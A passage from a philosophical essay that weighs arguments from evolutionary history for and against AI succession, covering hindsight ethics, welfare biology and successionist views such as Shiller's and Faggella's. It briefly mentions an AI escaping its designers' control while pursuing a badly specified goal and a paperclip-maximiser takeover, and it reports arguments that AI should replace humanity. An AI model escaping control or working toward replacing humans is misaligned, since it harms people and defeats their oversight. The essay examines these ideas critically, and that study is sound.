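| Spread of modern humans | From perhaps a few centuries in New Zealand to 10,000 years or more in South America | No | Only partly, since people had other food | No |
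| Earlier human technologies | Years to centuries | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AI | Years to decades | Yes | Yes, for now | Partly |

The **speed** of AI's development gives little reason for optimism. Anaerobic microbes had a very long time to retreat from oxygen, and Africa's animals had a long time to get used to hunters. Even the extinctions that followed humans' arrival were often slow. The forum post on extinctions describes them as sudden, but Svenning and colleagues reject the idea that humans wiped out large animals rapidly, since people in South America hunted now-extinct species for about 10,000 years. AI is changing within months. People can adapt faster than animals because we learn from one another and can change our laws, but passing a law may still take years.

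Unlike the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, AI is deliberately designed, which favours a good outcome. Developers try to make it useful and obedient, and they can withdraw a system that misbehaves. The nearest example in biology is the domestication of animals, but there the more capable species did the designing. There is no case in nature of a less capable species designing a more capable one, so we can't use evolutionary history to estimate how often this succeeds. AI's designers are also a small part of humanity, and what suits them may not suit everyone else.

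AI's dependence on people is encouraging at present but may not last. Mitochondria and their host cells can no longer live apart, but AI developers have strong commercial reasons to automate the work that AI needs from people. Each step will look like an ordinary improvement in a mine or a factory. The visible checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe will help only if somebody is prepared to stop at one.

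The power to foresee and choose is the most hopeful of the four. Unlike mammoths, which couldn't plan for the first people to cross into North America, humans can test AI systems, regulate them and decide not to build some of them. Scientific American's article argues that early choices matter most, because the animals that happened to survive the Cambrian period determined which major groups exist today. But it also says that steering AI would take more coherence and foresight than governments have shown over climate change. A company may also see a danger clearly and still press on because it expects its rivals to do so.

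On these four features, AI resembles earlier human technologies more than any upheaval in the history of life. This supports optimism, since humanity has survived all its inventions so far. But machines also took away weavers' living, and those machines, unlike AI, could not copy themselves or make plans. Design and foresight, the two features that most favour optimism, were absent from every natural upheaval in the table. They are good reasons for hope about AI, but they are also reasons to doubt the fifth premise, that AI resembles those upheavals in the ways that matter.

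## Ethics of hindsight: why those who inherit a change tend to approve of it

The sixth premise of the argument from evolutionary history is that inheritors' approval of an upheaval is good evidence that it was good. Most of us probably approve of at least one upheaval. Few of us would say we wish the asteroid had missed, so that dinosaurs lived on and humans never evolved. But it takes several more steps to conclude that the extinction was good, or that we should welcome another.

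### Gladness, value and reasons

Someone who says "it's a good thing the dinosaurs died out" could mean that she is glad it happened and would not change it if she could. She could mean that the world is better than it would otherwise have been. Or she could mean that anyone who could have decided beforehand would have had good reason to let it happen.

Being glad that something happened often goes together with thinking it was justified, as it does for a patient whose operation cures her, but people can also be glad of something that wasn't justified. Thomas Nagel, reviewing a book by the philosopher R. Jay Wallace in the London Review of Books, gives the example of a friend who breaks his promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your flight, and it crashes with no survivors. You can't wish he had kept his promise, but he still had no excuse for breaking it. Philosophers also often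 discuss the example of a girl who has a child at 14, when she is too young to look after him well, and comes to love him.

| Event | Are people glad of it afterwards? | Was it better than the alternative? | Was there good reason for it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful operation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The broken promise | Yes | Yes, for the passenger | No |
| The girl's decision to have a child at 14 | Yes | Probably not | No |
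| The asteroid impact | Most humans probably are | Unknown | Nobody chose it |

### Owing our existence to past disasters

In *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1979) made the best-known argument that past disasters did us no harm. He was answering the complaint that a good God would not have allowed so much suffering.

1. Who is born depends on which people have children together, and on which egg and sperm meet.
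2. Disasters affect both. Without the First World War, Adams's own parents would probably never have met.
3. The further back we look, the more of history our existence depends on. Almost certainly, none of us would exist if the disasters of the distant past had been very different.
4. If a person's life is worth living, an event without which she would never have lived can't have harmed her.
5. So most of the disasters that happened before we existed did not harm us, and God did not wrong us by allowing them.

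Adams credits the idea to the philosopher Leibniz, who had in mind people angry with Adam and Eve for bringing sin into the world. Leibniz compared them to a man who resents his noble father for marrying a woman of lower birth, even though the man would not have been born if his father had married someone else. In a later paper, Adams (2006) adds that anyone who accepts Darwin's account of human origins must think the same is true of every human generation.

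By this reasoning the asteroid did not harm us either, but the argument covers only those who came afterwards. Adams remarks that when we think of ancient evils, we are most tempted to say that they wronged our ancestors, not us. His five steps do not make the First World War any better for the soldiers who died in it. People who owe their existence to that war do not usually conclude that world wars are good or that there should be another. If gratitude for existing were a reason to welcome upheavals, it would also be a reason to welcome nearly every massacre and famine in history.

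Parfit (1984) argues in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of *Reasons and Persons*, that a person would never have existed if their parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual date. A big change in how people live therefore soon changes who is born, and after a century or two everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

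His example is a 14-year-old girl who has a child. The child has a bad start in life, though the child's life is still worth living. If she had waited a few years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. We would like to tell her that having a baby now is worse for her child, but this child would not exist if she waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the difficulty to two plausible ideas, that anything bad must be bad for someone and that any given person could very easily never have existed.

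Parfit still thinks it would be better if she waited. He suggests that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. Parfit says that if he were the child, grown up, he would agree that it would have been better if his mother had waited, without having to regret that she had him. If she loves him, it is not irrational for her to have no such regret either.

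We can likewise be glad to be here and still think that things might have gone better if the asteroid had missed. We can't use Parfit's rule to decide whether they would have, because it compares outcomes with equal numbers of people, and we have no reason to expect a world of humans and a world of dinosaurs to contain equal numbers of individuals.

Adams and Parfit both consider a community that uses up its natural resources. In Parfit's version, this makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. The people living in the worse period would not have existed without the policy, so it was not worse for them, and they might even be glad of it. Adams denies that this makes squandering resources acceptable. He thinks the main reason to conserve them is that we should care what kind of society our actions lead to. Inheritors could therefore approve of a decision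 that made their world much poorer than the one other people would have inherited.

### When future approval is a good guide

People often decide what to do by asking what they will later be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realised that she would be glad the next day to have worked, and concluded that she should. That seems sensible, but the girl of 14 could reason the same way in favour of having a child, since she knows she will love him and be glad she had him.

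Some cases of this reasoning are easy to reject. If a drug made people pleased with choices that were ruining their lives, their approval would be no evidence that the choices were good. The mother's case is different because Harman thinks her later gladness is perfectly reasonable and involves no mistake about the facts.

The strongest defence of hindsight is a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be at least as well informed and as good a judge of value as she is now, she should prefer it already. A similar principle about beliefs looks sound. If I know that tomorrow, with more evidence, I will believe that a bridge is unsafe, I should believe it today, because my later self is in effect an expert. A defender of the sixth premise could argue that incumbents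 should likewise defer to inheritors, who know how the upheaval turned out and may have had centuries to improve their values.

Harman replies that beliefs, unlike preferences, aim at the truth, and the truth about the bridge is the same today as tomorrow. What it is reasonable to prefer can change because we come to love different people. The mother loves her actual son, but before she conceives there is no boy to love, and she is only choosing between giving a child a worse start and giving a child a better one.

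If she waits, she will have a different son, whom Harman names Tommy, and she will be glad of that too. She would then have equally good reason to conclude that she should have a child now and that she should wait. Picking whichever choice would make her gladder would not help. Harman imagines Mary, who is barely managing with four children. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child and couldn't bear the thought of never having had it, while nobody feels that strongly about a sensible decision not to have another baby.

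Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually good reasoning. It works when we will be glad because things went better, as with the paper. It fails when we will be glad because we have become attached to someone, or because we can no longer identify with the person we would otherwise have been. In another of her examples, someone considering the army reserves expects to become tougher and more respectful of authority, and to start valuing these traits, so the approval would come from the change it was supposed to justify.

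Inheritors who approve of the upheaval that produced them have both of these problems. They love particular individuals who would not exist without it, and they can hardly identify with whoever would have existed in their place. If the inheritors were AI systems, their developers might also have trained them to express satisfaction no matter what had happened. Their approval would then be as uninformative as the approval of the people on the drug.

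Inheritors can still know more about a change than those who lived through it. Palaeontologists know far more about the asteroid than any animal alive at the time, and we should trust inheritors who say that a transition was peaceful, or that it starved millions, if they have good evidence. Later judges can also have better values. Many people now condemn forms of slavery that their ancestors accepted. Some of them would not have been born without the slave trade, and their judgement deserves particular weight because gratitude for their own existence can't explain it. Hindsight is a good guide when the judges have learned something relevant and would have reached the same verdict even if they did not owe their lives to the event.

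### Loving someone and deploring what made them possible

Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) is about how much of the past we commit ourselves to affirming when we are glad about something in the present. In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) defines affirming something as preferring, on balance, that it had not been otherwise. Some affirmation is conditional. Parents can be glad that firefighters rescued their children without being glad there was a fire. But the young mother's love for her child is unconditional, so Wallace thinks it commits her to affirming her decision to conceive, since the child would not exist without it.

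He uses the term "affirmation dynamic" for this spread of affirmation from a loved person to the events that led to that person's existence, and he sees no obvious place for it to stop. If some of our distant ancestors met in a refugee camp, we may be committed to affirming the war that drove them there. On this view, someone who loves her daughter unconditionally may be committed to affirming the death of the dinosaurs.

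Wallace's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the hindsight argument's, although his view sounds like support for it. He thinks wars and atrocities do not deserve to be affirmed, so our love commits us to attitudes that make no sense. He calls this a "modest form of nihilism". He also denies that later gladness can justify an earlier decision. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a painter like Gauguin, who abandons his family, goes to the South Seas and produces great work. Williams thought success could justify the decision in retrospect. Wallace replies that the painter may be unable to regret leaving and still have been wrong to leave.

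According to the London Review of Books, Wallace sees a further difference between the painter and the young mother. The person with the strongest complaint against the mother is her child, and the child is glad to be alive. The painter's family gained nothing from his decision and still have their complaint, so Wallace thinks the painter should feel deeply ambivalent about what he decided.

Several philosophers doubt that gladness about the present extends as far into the past as Wallace thinks. Nagel finds the idea extravagant and suggests a "statute of limitations", which would let us take the distant past as given without affirming or regretting it. If he is right, an event 66 million years ago is surely past the limit. *Can We Intend the Past* rejects the idea that looking back is a choice between courses of history. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace accepts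 that we can value Venice while being deeply ambivalent about the history that produced it. He admits he has no argument against people who love their families in the same conditional way, though he doesn't think many people do.

Another critic, Bernard Reginster, suggests that we could wish for a gentler history with the same people in it. Two ancestors who met while fleeing a famine might have met without one. This is easy to imagine for one couple, but much harder for a history without the asteroid, in which every one of our ancestors would still have to meet and conceive when they did. Someone who is glad only that intelligent life exists can more easily wish for a gentler history, because intelligent life might have evolved in some other way.

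In *Retrospection*, Setiya (2016) offers a different explanation of why we are attached to the lives we have. He argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the knowledge that such reasons exist. A review in Commonweal gives an example from his later book on midlife, in which a parent would not have had the children she deeply loves without a failed marriage. She may accept that a happier marriage would have made her life better, but she knows her children in detail and does not know the particular people and pleasures that would have filled that other life.

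In *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, Golub doubts that detailed knowledge is what makes it reasonable to be glad about the past. He believes his life would have been better if his parents had moved from Romania to France when he was a child, yet he is glad they stayed. He thinks his gladness would be just as reasonable if he learned everything about the life he missed. He thinks our attachment to particular people and projects, and to our own life story, justifies it. He also considers a less flattering explanation, that people overvalue whatever they already have.

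Whichever of these three explanations is right, people can prefer their actual lives even when they believe another life would have been better, which is a problem for the sixth premise. With the asteroid, we can hardly make the comparison, because we know our own world's music, cities and children but nothing specific about what would have lived here if the asteroid had missed.

### The asteroid from both sides

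The incumbents were the animals alive when the asteroid hit, most of which had no part in what followed. Many of them could probably suffer, and a great many died slowly of cold and hunger. The non-identity problem does not apply to these animals, because they already existed. In Parfit's example of straightforward harm, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child would have existed anyway, and would have been unhurt if the glass had not been there. Likewise, most of the animals killed by the asteroid's effects would have lived for a while longer if it had missed.

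Most mammal species in western North America also disappeared. The few individuals whose descendants led to us got nothing from our eventual existence, and the later success of mammals did not help those that starved.

We are among the inheritors, and for us the asteroid impact was either neutral or a great benefit. Parfit thinks one can reasonably hold either view, depending on whether one believes that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. Those who would have lived if the asteroid had missed have no opinion because they never existed. For the same reason, Adams would say that nobody wronged them.

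If the asteroid had missed, some descendants of the dinosaurs might eventually have taken up astronomy, worked out how close it came, and been thankful that it missed. They would have loved their own young and found it hard to take seriously the idea of a world run by mammals. Either outcome might have left inheritors who were grateful for it, so our approval alone can't show which outcome was better.

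Suppose a visitor to Earth 66 million years ago could have pushed the asteroid aside without sacrificing anything. Would she have had a reason to let it hit? She would know that the impact would kill an enormous number of animals, but she could not know that humans would evolve, and she would not yet love any of them. Adams suggests that God, who knows the future, might rightly love in advance what we can love only in retrospect. The visitor could not do that. Even if somebody told her about us, she would still need to know what we would replace.

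### The belief that the extinct deserved it

People find it easier to ignore the incumbents if they think the incumbents deserved their fate. *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs*, Moynihan's essay in *Noema*, traces the history of this belief. In 1916, peace campaigners toured American cities with a 15-foot papier-mâché stegosaurus named Jingo to protest against preparations for war. Their placards read "All armor plate, no brains, now he's dead!" More recently, Greenpeace celebrated the end of nuclear power in Germany with a sculpture of a dead tyrannosaur, and an activist stood beside it with a sign saying "PROGRESS".

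The theory of orthogenesis, popular around 1900, gave such views scientific support. It held that each lineage had a fixed lifespan and grew old much as a body does. Palaeontologists took elaborate horns and very large bodies as signs of "racial senility". Darwin's followers rejected the idea of a fixed lifespan, but they too thought that extinct species had usually lost to better ones. Darwin wrote in 1860 that if every vertebrate except the reptiles died, reptiles would in time become as highly developed as mammals.

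Moynihan shows that these ideas did great harm. European writers used them to present the killing of Indigenous peoples as a natural process that no one could stop, and therefore as nobody's crime. They wrote of peoples "improved out of existence". As late as 1930, one author compared "unlovely" human beings to the dinosaurs and called them "necessary waste".

The discovery in the 1980s that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs made this harder to believe. Survival was not entirely random, since a small body that needed little food may have helped an animal survive the cold and dark. But an animal that copes badly with a sudden winter has not failed at anything that matters morally. This holds even if the dinosaurs were already in decline before the impact, as some palaeontologists think.

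Sutton comes close to this habit of thought when he supports AI succession partly because he has a low opinion of the present world. He is not saying that anyone deserves to die, and he may be right about the world, but humanity's failings are not evidence that its successors will do better. He also claims that succession is inevitable, but something inevitable may still be terrible, and people have often called something inevitable when they were choosing it.

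### Choosing as incumbents

An AI transition would put humans in the dinosaurs' place, but unlike the dinosaurs, humans can influence what happens. Moynihan notes that we can blame someone for a disaster only if they could have acted otherwise. People meet that condition because they are deciding now what kinds of AI to build.

Someone who favours succession could adapt an argument from Adams. He imagines a society that keeps up its population by making everyone help pay for raising children, although some members would rather save the money and let the society slowly die out. He thinks it is fair to make them pay, because they would not exist if earlier members had not paid too. A supporter of succession might similarly argue that we owe our existence to creatures that died in earlier upheavals, so we have no right to object to the next one.

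This argument does not meet Adams's own conditions. The burden has to be necessary for a good end, and the benefits already received have to be examples of that end. If a policy happens to keep you off a plane that crashes, that luck does not make it fair to keep imposing the policy on you. The asteroid had no purpose, so our existence was the same kind of luck. Paying for other people's children is also a much smaller sacrifice than making way for another form of intelligence.

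However, Adams thinks it can be right for living people to bear a net loss for the sake of a fairly distant future, even if no future individual would be worse off without the sacrifice. The incumbents therefore have no automatic veto over an AI transition, which might be justified in this way even if it left them worse off. But its supporters would need reasons that people can examine beforehand. Adams says that when we judge whoever takes an action, what was preferable beforehand generally matters more than how things look in retrospect.

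The approval of successors is not such a reason, partly because it is easy to obtain. Wallace counts people as affirming their lives if, on balance, they prefer having lived to never having lived, and he acknowledges that this is a very low standard. Successors could meet it even if their society were cruel, dull and much worse than others that might have existed, and they could say that they approved without being conscious.

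If people remain in charge of AI, their great-grandchildren will probably be glad they did, and if AI systems replace humanity, those systems will probably be glad of that, assuming they can feel glad. People today therefore have to choose between these outcomes on other grounds, like the girl of 14, who would love whichever child she had. But unlike her possible children, billions of the people an AI transition would affect already exist and can say what they want before it happens.

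## Measures of a good outcome: survival, complexity, welfare or human values

The seventh premise of the argument from evolutionary history is that the things that grew after past upheavals, such as variety, complexity and intelligence, are the things worth caring about, or at least accompany them. A palaeontologist who counts species and a parent who wants her children to be happy could both call an outcome good and mean different things. The history of life looks very good by some measures and grim by others.

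### Survival

If a good outcome only requires that life survives, evolutionary history has gone about as well as it could. Life will almost certainly survive the arrival of AI too, because bacteria live deep in rock and under the sea floor, far from anything that people and machines are likely to fight over. But hardly anyone who worries about AI is worried about bacteria, and a planet where only those bacteria remained would still count as a good outcome by this measure.

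An optimist could choose a narrower measure, but the closer a measure comes to what people alive today want to know, the less historical evidence there is for it. If the measure is the survival of intelligence, including artificial intelligence, a world in which machines had killed everyone would still count as a good outcome. The survival of humanity would be very welcome, but most of the evolutionary record doesn't apply to it, because our species has not been through any of the Big Five mass extinctions.

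### Complexity

Three billion years ago the most complex organisms on Earth were single cells, and today they include whales and people. In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould explained how this apparent progress could happen without any tendency towards complexity. He imagined a drunk staggering at random between the wall of a bar and a gutter. The wall stops him in one direction, so he eventually falls into the gutter. Life likewise began close to the simplest form it could take, so it had room to spread only towards greater complexity.

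Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the lowest possible level of complexity. At each step, every lineage is equally likely to move up or down a level, except that a lineage at the bottom stays there instead of moving down. After 100 steps, the average lineage is seven or eight levels up and the highest is more than 30 levels up. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 80 and the highest is more than 300. Nothing favours complexity, and the bottom level is still the most common. Gould thought this was a fair picture of a world in which bacteria remain the most successful form of life.

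Biologists call this kind of trend passive. In a driven trend, increases outnumber decreases even among lineages well away from the minimum. In the 1990s, the biologist Daniel McShea set out ways to tell the two apart. For example, if a trend is driven, the simplest members of a group should usually become more complex too, and descendants should usually be more complex than their ancestors.

Whether complexity increases depends on the group. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008) compared ancient groups of crustaceans with their living relatives. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the living group had limbs more specialised for different jobs, which is good evidence of a driven trend. But the ancestors of mammals lost skull bones as they evolved, and many parasites have lost whole organs. Agüera y Arcas may therefore be right that some lineages tend to become more complex, but nobody has shown that life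 as a whole does, and a trend in crustacean limbs is a poor guide to what AI will do.

Even a driven trend towards complexity would not in itself be a trend towards anything good. The malaria parasite changes form several times as it passes between mosquitoes and people, and this complicated life cycle is one reason it is so hard to eradicate. Bernard Williams makes a related point about insects in *The Human Prejudice*. He calls their spread and variety as amazing as anything in evolution, yet farmers use insecticides without first proving that human beings are more impressive. He also cites Gould on the false impression of progress given by the usual drawings of the evolutionary tree.

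### Welfare

A better measure might be how well creatures' lives go for them. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of "welfare biology", which would study which animals can feel, whether their lives contain more enjoyment than suffering, and how people might improve the balance. He also gave a mathematical argument that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment.

Ng's argument starts from the fact that most animals die before they can breed. Feelings motivate animals, so natural selection should favour a large gap between how good success feels and how bad failure feels. But strong feelings presumably use energy and attention. Since failures greatly outnumber successes, the arrangement that uses the least of both is intense pleasure for the few that succeed and milder suffering for the many that fail. Ng concluded that the many would still suffer more in total than the few enjoyed.

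In 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in the model. Once they had corrected it, either suffering or enjoyment could come out ahead. A simplified version shows why. Suppose 100 animals fail for every one that succeeds, and the cost of a feeling rises with some power *p* of its intensity. The cheapest way to produce a given gap between the pleasure of success and the pain of failure is then

pleasure of one success ÷ pain of one failure = 100^(1/(p − 1))

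| Power *p* | Pleasure of one success, compared with the pain of one failure | Total suffering, compared with total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10,000 times | One hundredth |
| 2 | 100 times | Equal |
| 3 | 10 times | 10 times |

Nobody knows the right value of *p*, or whether pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce. Ng deserves credit for publishing the correction to his own best-known result.

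The philosopher Oscar Horta argues for the gloomy conclusion more directly, from the number of offspring animals produce. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and if the population is stable, only about two of her offspring will live to breed. Horta argues that most animals starve, freeze or get eaten soon after they come into existence, with little time for anything pleasant to make up for it. If so, the typical life in nature is short and bad, and the adult animals people see in documentaries are rare exceptions.

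One reply is that a great many young animals die as eggs or larvae, before they can feel anything. A brief life may also contain only brief suffering. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), Heather Browning and Walter Veit add that writers on the subject focus on deaths and pay too little attention to ordinary pleasures such as feeding, play and company. Horta's argument remains strong for species whose young can suffer from the start, but biologists don't know how many such species there are.

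Any welfare total also depends on how much weight each kind of animal gets. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or about 2.5 million for each person. If an ant's welfare matters a millionth as much as a human's, ants outweigh humanity by 2.5 to 1, but at a billionth their total is only 0.25% of humanity's. Showing that the asteroid raised or lowered the welfare of life on Earth would require a weight like this for every kind of animal, including the extinct ones.

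Before there were animals, there was probably no suffering or enjoyment on Earth. Whatever the balance since then, selection did not favour happiness for its own sake. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, notes that the pressures that shaped human bodies promoted our ancestors' survival rather than their well-being. He gives ageing and desires we can never satisfy as examples. This is awkward for optimists who appeal to evolution, since Shiller supports replacing humanity with AI partly because he thinks evolution did a poor job.

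### Human values

Most people want the future to contain love, friendship, curiosity, humour and art, as well as more pleasure than pain. Evolution produced creatures that value these things, which counts in its favour. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether these things would survive further evolution.

Bostrom calls the belief that evolution reliably leads to the good Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. Even if evolution has led to good outcomes so far, he does not think this shows that the trend will continue. He supports this with two scenarios in which evolution keeps producing intelligent and complex things while everything we care about disappears.

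In one of them, people have learned to run human minds on computers. These minds can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised modules, much as a firm pays an outside company to do its accounts. A mind that buys a better module for arithmetic or planning earns more than one that does not, so the practice spreads. Each replacement is sensible, but the modules may not be conscious. After enough replacements, much intelligent work could be done without anyone experiencing it.

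In the other scenario, digital minds may or may not be conscious, but they no longer have fun. Bostrom suggests that music, dancing, jokes and conversation may have evolved partly as displays, as a peacock's tail did. Only a healthy person can spare the energy to dance well. If digital minds had an easier way to prove their quality, such as letting others inspect their code, minds that spent time on dancing would lose out to minds that only worked. Selection favours whatever reproduces best in the conditions of the time, so the same process that produced play and friendship would eliminate them.

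Both worlds would score very high on complexity. An observer who counted inventions or measured trade volume might think them the greatest success in Earth's history.

Bostrom presents these as possibilities and does not claim that either is likely. They also require fierce competition between minds that copy themselves. Owners of land or capital could live as they liked for a long time if the law protected their property, even if they were much less efficient than their neighbours. But that protection would come from people's choices, not from evolution. Bostrom thinks the only lasting remedy in some circumstances would be worldwide coordination to change what evolution rewards. He calls a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level a singleton, which could be a democratic world government or something far worse.

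### The case for AI succession

Supporters of AI succession often describe it in evolutionary terms. Sutton called it the next step in the universe's development. Long before that, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that our genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" after four billion years of competition. He looked forward to a world that belonged to "the children of our minds". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes the physicist Max Tegmark's version. Most organisms are Life 1.0 and can change only through evolution, humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn, and machines that can redesign their own hardware are Life 3.0. Shapiro once believed that humanity was a stepping stone to such machines, but no longer does.

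The numbering is based only on how much of itself a thing can change, so 3.0 is not necessarily an improvement on 2.0 in the way a new software version would be. A machine that can redesign everything about itself could make itself kinder or remove whatever kindness it had.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market-research company, has organised much of the recent discussion. He wants people to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Sigal Samuel attended his symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame further and experience bliss that no human could imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress,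 said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Shiller offers a more careful argument with the same conclusion. It has four main steps.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
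2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as cruelty, irrational desires and the decline of old age.
3. We should make future generations much better off whenever the sacrifice for us would be fairly small, even if different individuals come to exist as a result.
4. The same land, energy and materials would support better lives if we used them for artificial creatures instead of human ones.

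Shiller concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction, but he rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children in place of biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

Much of the moral argument depends on the third step, which Shiller defends by comparison with a principle that most people accept. It would be wrong to go on heating the planet for a small economic gain, even though the people who suffered from it would owe their existence to our decision. He argues that if we have reason not to choose a worse future for a small benefit, we also have reason to make a small sacrifice for a better one. Shiller thinks we can't avoid this conclusion by saying that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them,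 because of the non-identity problem: neither choice makes any particular future person better or worse off. He adds that nearly every major policy has some bad effects in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if only harms counted.

He also considers whether imperfection gives our lives depth. Struggle may be good, he says, but it would be remarkable if humans happened to have exactly the right amount of misery. Designers could give artificial creatures whatever difficulties were good for them, even neurotic insecurities about romance. Some people would rather cure human defects than replace humans, but he thinks starting from scratch will probably be easier, because our bodies were never made for easy repair. Even if humanity is valuable for its contribution to variety, he says, artificial creatures could vary much more than we do, and a few small human communities could remain.

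The weakest step is the claim that the plan would require little sacrifice. For many people, having children and expecting them to have children of their own is a large part of a good life, and giving that up would be a heavy sacrifice. Shiller says that nobody need be barred from having children, but then some people would have them and humanity would not die out. A voluntary plan that required little sacrifice would probably end with humans sharing the planet with the new creatures, which is a much less alarming proposal.

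In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that artificial offspring might even benefit people alive now. He thinks our lives mean more if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial beings could help ensure they do. For instance, a scientist might care more about a long research project if she expected someone to finish it. The benefit would depend on the successors being enough like us to take an interest in our projects.

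### The successors' minds

Each of these arguments requires successors that are conscious, or good, or recognisably like us. The astronomer Martin Rees makes consciousness an explicit condition in his interview with Faggella, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes the opposite case, an AI that turns the world into paperclips. This AI has no art or philosophy, does science only to make paperclips faster, and erases every trace of human history to use the atoms. The essay treats the most likely future as something between that world and a good one, with consciousness among the traits that would determine which it is closer to.

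The history of life can't show whether AI systems would have feelings. We think dogs feel pain partly because they behave as we do when hurt, and partly because they inherited similar nerves and brains from ancestors we share. AI systems have no such ancestry. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not they have any. Shiller argues that if artificial neurons did everything ours do, we would be under considerable pressure to think they produced experience too. That may be so, but the support would come from neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, not from the record of past extinctions.

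Natural selection can explain why a mother bear protects her cubs, which carry her genes, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to care about us or anything else we value. Shiller answers that people would design AI to care, so his argument depends on how well engineers can control what they build. If a system built as a tool escaped that control while pursuing a badly specified goal, it would be our successor only in the sense that it came after us.

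Shiller accepts that someone can avoid his conclusion by doubting that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. He calls this doubt very reasonable but warns that it does not answer the moral question. If better evidence arrives, people who relied on the doubt will have to decide whether they would welcome replacement by creatures that really were happier and kinder.

### Taking the human side

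Williams would have let people refuse even then. Some critics say that anyone who puts human beings first must believe that humans are important to the universe. Williams replies that things can only be important to someone, not to the universe, and that it is hardly surprising that human beings are more important to us. The same error lies behind the feeling that human life is absurd because space is so vast. Williams quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

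A harder objection is that "she's one of us" is what racists and sexists say. Williams points out that few of them treated race or sex alone as a sufficient reason. When they had to justify themselves, they invented false claims about intelligence or character. By contrast, if we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, that alone is enough for us to try to rescue them, without first checking whether they can reason or speak. If we looked for a deeper justification for favoring humans over insects, we would have to say that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for beetles, and Williams thinks nobody can make sense of "simply better".

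At the end of the essay he takes up a science-fiction case in which benevolent, reasonable aliens have their own opinion of us and are ready to manage our affairs and rid us of our prejudices. Even then, he thought, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He also warned that hopes for self-improvement "can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred", which fits some of the people at Faggella's symposium. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes both passages.

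Critics have found gaps in the argument. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, points out that a person can deny that humans matter most without taking the universe's point of view, since humans who side with animals are also judging from a human standpoint. Julian Savulescu complains that Williams underestimates how much favouring one's species resembles racism, a charge that *A Sensible Speciesism?* tries to answer. Savulescu's complaint has some force, because a slave-owner who gave up his false theories and said only that white people were more important to him would have been more honest but just as wrong.

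But accepting succession goes much further than treating outsiders fairly. We can condemn cruelty to animals, or to conscious machines, without agreeing to die out for their benefit. Few people who oppose racism think that any race should give up having children so that a happier one can use its land. Williams's reasoning is more persuasive as a defence of refusing such sacrifices than as an excuse for ignoring other creatures.

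The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. On this view, impartial reasons may favour survival for a time but will probably end up favouring extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic choice between the two. *Why I am not a successionist*, a forum post, firmly defends partiality, favouring the spread of our own descendants to other planets even if an AI successor could produce more value in total. It treats the evolution of humans from apes as very different from an imagined case in which chimpanzees raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over.

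The same writer would still try to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly certain anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take a similar position in *Human Extinction and AI*. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent its extinction, but that a successor might preserve some of that value if a pandemic or climate change threatened to wipe us out. Some of what passes for support for succession is only support for this kind of contingency plan, which is very different from choosing to bring about our own extinction.

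### The dispute in 2026

In her article, Samuel reports on the successionist movement and tries to answer it. Like Williams, she thinks value is always value to someone: "And we're valuable to us." But she believes successionists are right that humans will not stay the same for a million years. Farming altered our jaws, and brain implants may alter much more. She also believes traditional humanism has no good way to decide which changes to accept, so people who simply insist on preserving humanity as it is leave that question to the successionists. She also argues in Vox that the movement has gained political power through wealthy technologists who want to escape democratic control.

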